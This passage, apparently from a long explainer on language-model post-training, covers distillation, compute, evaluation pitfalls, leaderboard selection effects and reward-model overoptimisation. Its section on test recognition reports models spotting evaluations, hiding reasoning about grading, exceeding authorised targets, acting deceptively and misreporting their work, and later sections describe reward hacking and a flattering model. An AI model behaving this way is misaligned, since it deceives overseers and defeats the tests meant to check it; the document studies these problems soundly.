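Distillation can also make the student worse at some tasks. MiMo-V2-Flash rose from 76.9 to 84.4 on one maths competition, ahead of its teacher, but fell from 90.1 to 86.2 in creative writing. The writing score fell even though the teacher there was an unchanged copy of the student, used because there was no writing specialist. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on NVIDIA's October models, reports that some benchmarks peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined. The team split the distillation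 for the Super model into two stages. Teams that merge specialists therefore still have to decide when to stop.

### How much computing power goes into this?

Seed1.5-VL used 1.3 million GPU hours for pre-training, 60,000 for reinforcement learning and 24,000 for its reward model. The last two total about 6% of the pre-training figure.

The balance between pre-training and post-training now seems very different at the largest developers. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rose from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. This is partly because reinforcement learning tasks have become much longer. Lambert cites a production run at Microsoft AI in which a typical attempt at a software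 engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

These shares are an outside firm's estimates, and neither company has published a breakdown. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, offers only a rough cross-check because it doesn't separate out post-training. It estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 computing power went to research and training and the other half to serving users. It also estimates that the company's total computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so pre-training could have lost most of its share without shrinking much, if at all.

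Much of the 55% may have gone on experiments and abandoned runs rather than on the final versions of the models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examined the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that most of their research computing went on work other than final training runs. The same may be true of OpenAI and Anthropic.

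### Three loops, one inside another

The word "iteration" can refer to any of three loops, which run at very different speeds.

| Loop | What happens in one pass | What developers can change between passes |
|---|---|---|
| Updates within a run | The policy writes a batch of answers, gets its rewards and adjusts its weights | Usually nothing, because the run is automatic |
| Rounds before release | Developers train a version, evaluate it and prepare the next | Prompts, SFT data, reward models and teachers |
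| Product updates after release | Users get a new version, and developers study how it does | Any of these, plus the goals themselves |

Seed1.5-VL shows how the two inner loops fit together. In each pass of the innermost loop, the policy generated 4,096 answers and was trained on them in eight steps of 512 before generating more. A full reinforcement learning run repeats this many times, and each of ByteDance's four rounds included such a run. If a reward has a flaw, every pass of the innermost loop can push the policy further towards exploiting it, and developers can usually correct the reward only between rounds.

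The outermost loop can run for a long time without a new base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base as GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement. Developers can also release updates under an existing model name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, where it had to withdraw a version that flattered users. Meta's AI characters also went through this loop.

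OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not described the post-training of their current flagship models in as much detail as Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA have described theirs, and Anthropic's account of its weekly cycle dates from 2022. Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those that use multi-teacher distillation, but his slide cites no OpenAI document for this. None of the three companies has published how many rounds its flagship models go through or how much human feedback goes into each round.

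## How do developers judge whether a new version is better?

A round usually produces several candidates, trained with different data or settings. Developers have six main ways to judge whether any of them should replace the current version. Most teams run the cheaper ones on every candidate and the expensive ones only on the most promising candidates.

| Instrument | Cost | What it detects best | Known bias |
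|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model score | Very low, since the model already exists | Whether training raised its own target | Overrates answers that exploit its mistakes |
| Language model as judge | Low, a model call or two per pair of answers | Differences between open-ended answers | Favours long answers and its own style |
| Fixed benchmark | Low for short questions, higher for long tasks | Gains and losses in skills with checkable answers | Often rewards guessing, and covers only what it asks |
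| Human comparison | Roughly $18 per comparison | Which answer people prefer on reading it | Favours style over errors that are hard to spot |
| Expert hands-on testing | Days of skilled people's time | Faults nobody thought to measure | Small samples, shaped by each tester's habits |
| Live A/B test | Little per user, but it takes time and exposes real users | What people do in ordinary use | Favours what pleases users in the short term |

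Lambert's estimate of $25 million for Llama 2's preference data, divided by its 1.4 million comparisons, gives about $18 per comparison. At that price, having three people each judge answers to 584 prompts would cost about $31,000 per candidate.

### What the cheap judges prefer

A reward model's score shows whether training produced the behavior the developers chose to reward, but not whether they chose the right behavior. For that reason, Meta added a second reward model to its checks of Llama 2. More commonly, developers show two answers to a separate language model and ask which is better, ideally once in each order.

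Automatic judges have biases. *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 Interconnects essay, describes how preference tuning had produced increasingly wordy models because automatic judges favoured long answers. The problem became so bad that two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length. These corrections don't address biases towards headings, confident phrasing or flattery.

GPT-4, the usual judge at the time, also favoured answers that resembled its own. Developers often used GPT-4 to label their preference data too, so a model could learn in training to write the kind of answers GPT-4 favoured and then score well for them in the evaluation. Interconnects points to papers whose results put 7-billion-parameter models ahead of GPT-4, and dismisses the idea that preference tuning could have achieved this.

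Newer judges may be less biased. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher ratings, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The test measures only the effect of the label, so it would not detect a judge's preference for a familiar style.

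### What people notice

Human comparisons aren't affected by a model's biases, but raters often read quickly and may miss a wrong date in a well-written answer. Experts who spend hours with a candidate model can follow up on anything odd, which is how Meta's team caught the loss of rhyming ability in Llama 2-Chat V3. But two experts may try quite different things, so it is hard to tell whether a new version is worse or just had a tougher tester.

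In a live A/B test, developers randomly give some users the new version and the rest the old one, then compare how the groups behave. If 40% of people normally come back the next day, a developer would need about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a percentage point. Even a clear result shows only that people came back more often, which could be because the answers were better or because they were more flattering. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o that had looked good in its A/B test.

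### How choosing the best candidate spoils a test

Suppose a team trains ten candidates, all exactly as good as the current version. It compares each one with the current version on 584 prompts, the size of Meta's helpfulness test for Llama 2. Every candidate's true win rate is 50%, but the measured rate will vary with the prompts and with the randomness in the answers. The standard error gives the typical size of that variation:

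√(0.5 × 0.5 / 584) ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points

A single candidate that is no better or worse than the current version is as likely to score below 50% as above it. But the team picks the highest of ten independent results, which on average lies 1.54 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, that is 3.2 points, so the winner will appear to beat the current version about 53.2% of the time even though nothing has improved.

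This happens even if none of the 584 prompts enters the training data, because the team uses the test scores to choose a version. If the team tests ten candidates in each of five rounds on the same prompts, the best of the fifty will look about 4.7 points better by luck.

The calculation assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. In practice, the candidates share the prompts, the opponent and most of their training, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected lead of the best of ten falls to about 2.3 points. Real candidates also differ in quality, and if their true win rates vary about as much as the measurement error does, roughly half of the winner's lead will be genuine.

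The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new prompts that played no part in choosing it. A bigger test also helps, but slowly. It would take about 5,900 prompts to keep luck from adding a point or more to the score of the best of ten candidates. Neither remedy removes a judge's bias. If the judge favors long answers, the team will tend to pick a long-winded candidate, which will then win again on the new prompts.

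### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Selection can distort public rankings too. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies most reward models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They found that the Arena had let some developers test several variants privately and publish only the best one's score. They counted 27 private variants tested by Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, compared with 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

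To see how much this could help, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models ranked between them. A 17-point lead corresponds to winning about 52.4% of contests. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

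The gain from testing 27 variants is less clear. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 points from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile. The identical copies allow a rough check. If their margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points above the group's average through luck. A larger gain would require real differences between the variants, and part of it would then reflect voters' real preference for the winning model.

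The Arena's operators disputed the study. They invited all developers to submit more models and said the process was not unfair just because some developers chose to run more tests than others. They also defended leaving out the scores of unreleased models, since the public could not try those models. Equal access would answer the complaint about favouritism, but it wouldn't correct a published score that is the highest of several. New votes on the released model would correct it, provided that the Arena did not count votes from the private test. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every result and limit the number of private variants, suggesting a maximum of three at a time.

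Developers can also learn from the Arena's prompts and votes. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks showed little benefit, so a model can improve greatly on the kind of prompt a leaderboard uses without getting much better in general.

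### What an average score hides

A test can be free of selection effects and still miss a difference that users would notice. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

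The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. This gap affects comparisons between versions, as the results for two successive OpenAI models show.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Single attempts correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Highest | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Highest | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 96.1% | 80.9% |
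| GPT-6.2 Astra | Low | 94.9% | 74.3% |

At the highest setting, the newer model's one-point gain on single attempts is within the margin of error, but its nine-point gain in consistency is less likely to be due to chance. At the low setting, the newer model scores lower on both measures, though this could be due to chance, since the margins of error on the stricter measure are about seven points. It also wrote much less reasoning at that setting, averaging 14 tokens per answer compared with the older model's 65. Which version looks better therefore depends on both the measure and the setting.

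Developers' own results can combine scores from tests run at different settings. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Both choices make sense, but the safety scores don't show how safe the model is at the settings used to measure its capability.

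The stricter measure also helps developers see what to fix. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly, a 97.8% success rate would produce 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. The actual figure is 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time and half from questions it missed only sometimes. Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbol problems than with vision problems, which accounted for most of the wrong answers.

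Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade the answers. A check by a Claude model suggested that about 3% of the answers marked wrong might be defensible, but it did not test for wrong answers marked right.

Most benchmarks also leave out calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Suppose the old version answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and says it doesn't know the other 30. If the new version guesses at those 30 and gets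 6 right, the score rises from 70 to 76, but the number of wrong answers rises from 0 to 24.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. That assumption has become harder to defend, especially for tests of honesty and instruction-following. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra listed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

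OpenAI's new model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. That is plausible, but it depends on how much a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, which can't be determined by counting the signs that it has recognised one.

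A perfect score can also be hard to interpret. After OpenAI models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Even if a model does not recognise that it is being tested, zero failures in 100 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

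METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already warned that much better results from future models could make it more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. It concluded that tests before release cannot rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task itself, and notes that such reasoning may not stay visible during training. A model that mentions the test less often could therefore still be reasoning about it just as much.

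Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones, because a model that recognises a test is less likely to misbehave in it. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after it acted deceptively in internal tests, took actions without permission and misreported what it had done. OpenAI was applying a minimum standard, which a new version can fail even if it beats the old one on every benchmark.

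### Held-out, refreshed and regression sets

Developers can protect an evaluation by keeping some questions out of both training and the routine selection of versions. A good result on this held-out set is evidence that a model can handle questions it hasn't memorised. But the set becomes less reliable as a team uses it to choose between versions, because the winning score is partly luck. Careful teams therefore use one set to choose a version and another for the final check.

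Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. Other developers can't train on the private questions. But the researchers work at Google, which had several models in the comparison, so for those models the protection depends on Google's internal rules.

A refreshed set replaces old questions with new ones that could not have been used to train the model or to choose earlier versions. But the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. If the old version scored 80% on last month's set and the new version 75% on this month's, the model may be worse or the questions may be harder. Running both versions on the new set solves this problem, much as Meta did with each new batch of Llama 2-Chat comparisons.

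A regression set instead keeps the same questions, to check that a new version can still do what earlier ones could. Fifty requests for rhyming poems might have shown that Llama 2-Chat's V3 had become worse at rhyming. If 45 poems had rhymed properly before and only 35 did afterwards, the drop would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. The set would not detect losses in skills it left out, such as writing limericks in Spanish. Using many such sets also produces false alarms. With 40 sets and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a harmless update will set off two on average.

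Repeating a check on each new version can reveal a decline that a higher overall score would hide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on an October update, lists checks for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), false statements and performance in cases that users had flagged. It also includes a test called "blocker deception", which appears again in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). With GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. According to Mowshowitz, this only partly repaired the loss.

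## What happens when a model is optimised too hard against one reward model?

Overoptimisation starts when a policy's proxy reward keeps rising but its gold reward no longer does. Finding that point with human annotators would be very expensive, because they would have to compare answers from many stages of many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding experiment on the subject, avoided this cost by replacing the annotators with a large reward model.

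### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to score pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time and tracked how both the proxy and the gold model scored it.

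The experiments used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It involves no fine-tuning, so the policy never changes.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the policy wrote 10 answers, a small proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest. When it wrote 100, the top-scoring answer was a muddled sentence about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34, on a scale where the original policy averages zero. Results for single prompts are noisy, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

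### Two curves and a peak

The curves show gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Gao and colleagues used the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They found a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the curves to the results. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that rise. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF.

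The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Even 60,000 answers give a KL divergence of only about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula was the best of several they tried, and it can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope is zero:

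α − β ln d − β = 0

This gives ln d = α/β − 1, so the gain peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1). There, α − β ln d* equals β, so the peak gain is βd*. The gain falls back to zero when ln d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times d*.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The peak is then at e³, or about 20.

| Distance d | KL divergence in nats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3.0 |
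| 10 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 3.1 |
| 55 | about 3,000 | 0 |

A policy that goes only half as far as the peak gets 85% of the possible gain, while one that goes twice as far gets 61%. These percentages are the same for any α and β. If the formula holds, stopping somewhat too early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing PPO with best-of-n. PPO used far more of it, both in improving the answers and in making them worse. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing, add to the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' results looked much more alike, and PPO's gold score peaked somewhat higher.

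### How answer length can mislead a reward model

To explain the fall, Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's division of Goodhart's law into four effects. Answer length can illustrate all four.

The regressional effect comes from random error. Suppose the reward model's score equals true quality plus some noise, which happens to favour a longer answer on one prompt and a shorter one on the next. The top-scoring answer will usually be good, but it will usually also have had a lucky error. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of the proxy gain that is real equals

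variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the variance of the noise is a third that of quality, a four-point gain in the proxy score brings a three-point gain in quality. This kind of noise therefore slows the rise in quality but cannot make the curve turn down.

The extremal effect can lower the gold reward. For example, if the answers in the preference data run from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones are usually better, the reward model learns that longer is better. The policy then starts writing 2,000-word answers, where the rule no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think this effect causes most of the fall in gold reward. It is a form of distribution shift, so retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons reduces it, although *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* still found a little overoptimisation after four rounds.

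In the causal effect, length correlates with quality but does not cause it. Answers with more information tend to be longer, but a policy that pads its answers adds length without information, which raises its score without improving quality.

The adversarial effect requires a policy that actively manipulates its reward model, for instance by padding its answers because it has worked out that length earns reward. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for this and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models were capable of it. This is a good reason to be cautious about applying curves from GPT-3-era models to those of 2026.

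### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores in the original experiment. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all of them and β fell steadily with size. The formula for the peak has β inside an exponent, so a small fall in β changes the peak a lot. If β in the example above were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the peak would move from d = 20 to d = 55 and its height would rise from 5 to about 11. A modest error in estimating β can therefore make the predicted peak very wrong.

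Size still helps with newer kinds of reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges that are language models and give their verdicts in words. Judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, then used to train story-writing policies through online DPO, which keeps drawing fresh pairs of answers from the current policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best judge was the largest one that gave its verdict without reasoning first. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already bigger than the policy.

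The original experiment also gave weak evidence that reward models with equal losses on held-out comparisons are equally hard to exploit. But in experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size, yet produced the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy after 250 steps of its own training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than after 300 steps, when it was 82.3%. A team that chooses its reward model by accuracy on a fixed test could therefore choose one that trains a worse policy.

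The case against reasoning judges is weaker. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, and the gold judge was itself non-reasoning, so it may have scored policies higher when they were trained with judges like it. When the team had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge only 42 times.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, while using 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Above the threshold, every proxy reward model improved with more data, but the researchers found no simple formula for how much.

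Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is much smaller than ln M, the policy leaves some of what the data could teach it unused. If K is much larger, the extra movement brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. So a developer with more data can afford to let the policy move further, but only a little further. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises ln M from 9.2 to 11.5, and the gain, if exactly proportional, by about 12%.

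They tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, but plain ln M explained 99.0%. The experiment shows strongly diminishing returns and rules out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, although the square root of ln M fit better for the larger proxies.

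These figures do not give a stopping point for PPO, because Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy. KL divergence grows so much faster under PPO that a limit of 11.5 nats could stop it long before its peak.

### Does a larger policy overoptimise sooner?

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger, more capable one found the reward model's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers acknowledged that two sizes are limited evidence.

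Later evidence is mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to satisfy a rubric, a list of written criteria for each prompt. A weak judge, GPT-4o mini, decided which criteria each answer met. At regular checkpoints, three stronger models checked the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to this judge. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected began at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

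Raychev and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger policies' gold scores peaked earlier when trained with a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while the two smaller ones were near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence, so the larger policies may have peaked earlier because they moved further from the initial policy with each step. With non-reasoning judges, larger policies reached higher gold scores and showed no early decline.

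### The KL penalty as a brake

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping training early. Policies at the same KL divergence had about the same gold reward whatever the strength of the penalty, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. The penalty did raise the proxy score for a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

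Some developers now omit the penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that NVIDIA set it to zero for about 800 steps of RLHF against a 72-billion-parameter reward model. In the story-writing experiments, the weakest of five settings for DPO's version of the constraint gave the highest gold score. Those runs may have ended before the policy reached its peak, so the result doesn't show that constraints are harmful.

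Whether a KL penalty can work depends partly on how often the reward model makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares two cases mathematically. If very large errors are extremely rare ("light-tailed"), relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base model, even with the penalty. The reward models examined in the paper appeared to be light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring. But gold reward still fell in the OpenAI experiment, probably because a real reward model's errors depend on the kind of answer it is scoring and get worse as the policy's answers become less familiar to it.

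### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting points, their win rates rose and then fell. With a loose KL constraint, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the training data.

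The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. The smaller models relied more heavily on length as a cue, but the rise and fall remained when the researchers added a length correction to DPO, so the models were exploiting more than length.

The formula from reinforcement learning and a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, both fitted these win rates well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve for DPO but don't show which formula describes it.

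A toy example from Rafailov and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contains two contradictory labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% achieves that, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on C, which no annotator has judged, and splits the rest equally between A and B. Real preference data covers only a minute fraction of the possible answers, so DPO can shift probability to many others that, like C, were never judged.

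### How far can a synthetic judge be trusted?

The gold reward model is only a proxy for human judgment. In the sponge riddle, the answer selected from 30,000 was a pothole, described as "a structural vulnerability". The gold model scored this wrong answer at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, a sponge, so the change counted as an improvement in the experiment.

Gao and colleagues pointed out two further limits of their experiment. The proxy and gold reward models are built in much the same way, so they may make similar mistakes, and the measured gap could be too small. Annotators also sometimes choose an answer that only looks right, and a policy can exploit that just as it exploits a reward model's errors. The experiment covers the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people really want.

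Raychev and colleagues had a similar problem with their larger gold judge. One highly rated policy, at its peak, opened 94% of its stories with the same line. A reader who saw several of these stories would probably have rated them lower.

More recent studies have used judges that differ more from the one in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained policies on rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but every 20 steps they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to questions from other benchmarks too. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

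The 44-point gap on the medical questions does not by itself prove overoptimisation, because GPT-4o mini may score too generously. But a judge that is always too generous by the same amount raises the whole curve without changing its shape, so, as Yang and colleagues argue, this bias cannot make one score fall while the other rises. They could not rule out that the stronger judge's errors changed with the policy's style.

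A better training judge reduces the problem because it can apply the rubric more accurately, but it can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge peaked at step 200 on a separate benchmark and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with a stronger judge was still improving at the end of its run. Even then, judges who rated the answers without a rubric preferred those the model gave before training.

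The rise and fall in quality also appears on tasks with known answers, which is the best evidence that it is more than a quirk of using one model to grade another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports best-of-n results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As the number of candidate answers grew, the share of correct final answers first rose and then fell.

Optimising hard against a reward model does not always reduce true quality, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that misjudges every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that with best-of-n, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once, so it may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and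 then fall, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on where the reward model's errors lie, particularly on whether it most overrates the answers it scores highest.

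## How much does each further round add?

A new reward model lets a policy keep improving after the old one becomes unreliable. The extra gain could be the same each round, or shrink to nothing after a few rounds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* extends its single-round law to predict this gain, and later experiments show where the prediction fails.

### A formula for k rounds

Suppose a policy moves a total distance d from its starting point, where distance is again the square root of the KL divergence. It covers this distance in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Putting d/k into the single-round law gives the gain from one round:

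(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k))

Adding up k of these gives the total:

gold reward = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Compared with one long round over the same distance, the policy gains an extra βd ln k.

To get this result, Gao and colleagues made two simplifying assumptions. The first is that α and β stay constant, so each new reward model guides the improved policy as well as the first one guided the original. The second is that distances add up, so two rounds that each move the policy a distance of 10 leave it 20 from its start.

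The formula's prediction for further rounds depends on whether the total distance is fixed. The table uses the same made-up values as before, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Rounds | Gold reward with total distance fixed at 20 | Added by the last round | Best total distance if it can grow | Gold reward at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 40 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 60 | 15.1 |
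| 4 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 80 | 20.1 |
| 8 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 161 | 40.2 |

With the distance fixed, each doubling of k adds βd ln 2, or about 3.5. But the first doubling takes one extra round, the second takes two and the third takes four, so each round adds less than the one before. A developer who keeps every version close to the original model should expect this pattern.

If the distance can grow, the peak is where the slope of the formula is zero:

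α − β ln d + β ln k − β = 0

This gives d* = k × e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd*. Both are proportional to k, so the eighth round adds 5.0, the same as the first. But the policy ends up very far from the original. KL divergence is the square of the distance, so it rises from about 400 nats after one round to about 26,000 after eight.

So the formula does not predict that gains will flatten across rounds if a team runs each round to its best point. If they do flatten, either the coefficients have got worse or the distances from each round have not added together.

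The formula can't hold for every k, since splitting a fixed distance into enough rounds would then give unlimited reward. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail above some number of rounds but did not determine that number. They also pointed out that new reward models don't reduce the losses captured by α, such as those from random noise in the scores, which slows improvement in every round.

### Four rounds with a small model

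In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of tuning on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better answer in each pair. They trained a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, on these labels, then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

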